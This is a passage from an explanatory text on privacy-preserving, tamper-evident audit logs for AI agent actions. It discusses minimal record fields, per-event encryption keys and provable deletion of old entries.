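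The second record can often be much smaller than the first. In Zhao's email example, the gateway needs to record only the sender, the recipient, the time and a hash of the attachment. The auditor can match the hash to the one in the grant without seeing the document. Zhao recommends keeping only the fields that the decision rule needs, and limiting who can read them and for how long.

Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the content of each event and store it separately from the log, which holds hashes and basic facts such as the tool and the time. Each event has its own key, so a company can let an auditor read three events out of a thousand without revealing the rest. This protection assumes the company chooses what to disclose. A court that obtained the key for a whole batch of events could read all of them.

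Privacy rules may also require a company to delete old data, which seems to conflict with a log that nobody can change. Crosby and Wallach's tree lets the logging machine remove events that meet an agreed condition, such as age, and prove that it removed no others. Nobody can then use the log to check claims about the deleted events, so the shop would have to keep its refund entries at least as long as customers can dispute a refund.

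Some claims can be checked only if the record stores the content itself. A hash can show that the agent sent the approved document, but checking that the document contained no other customers' addresses requires reading it.
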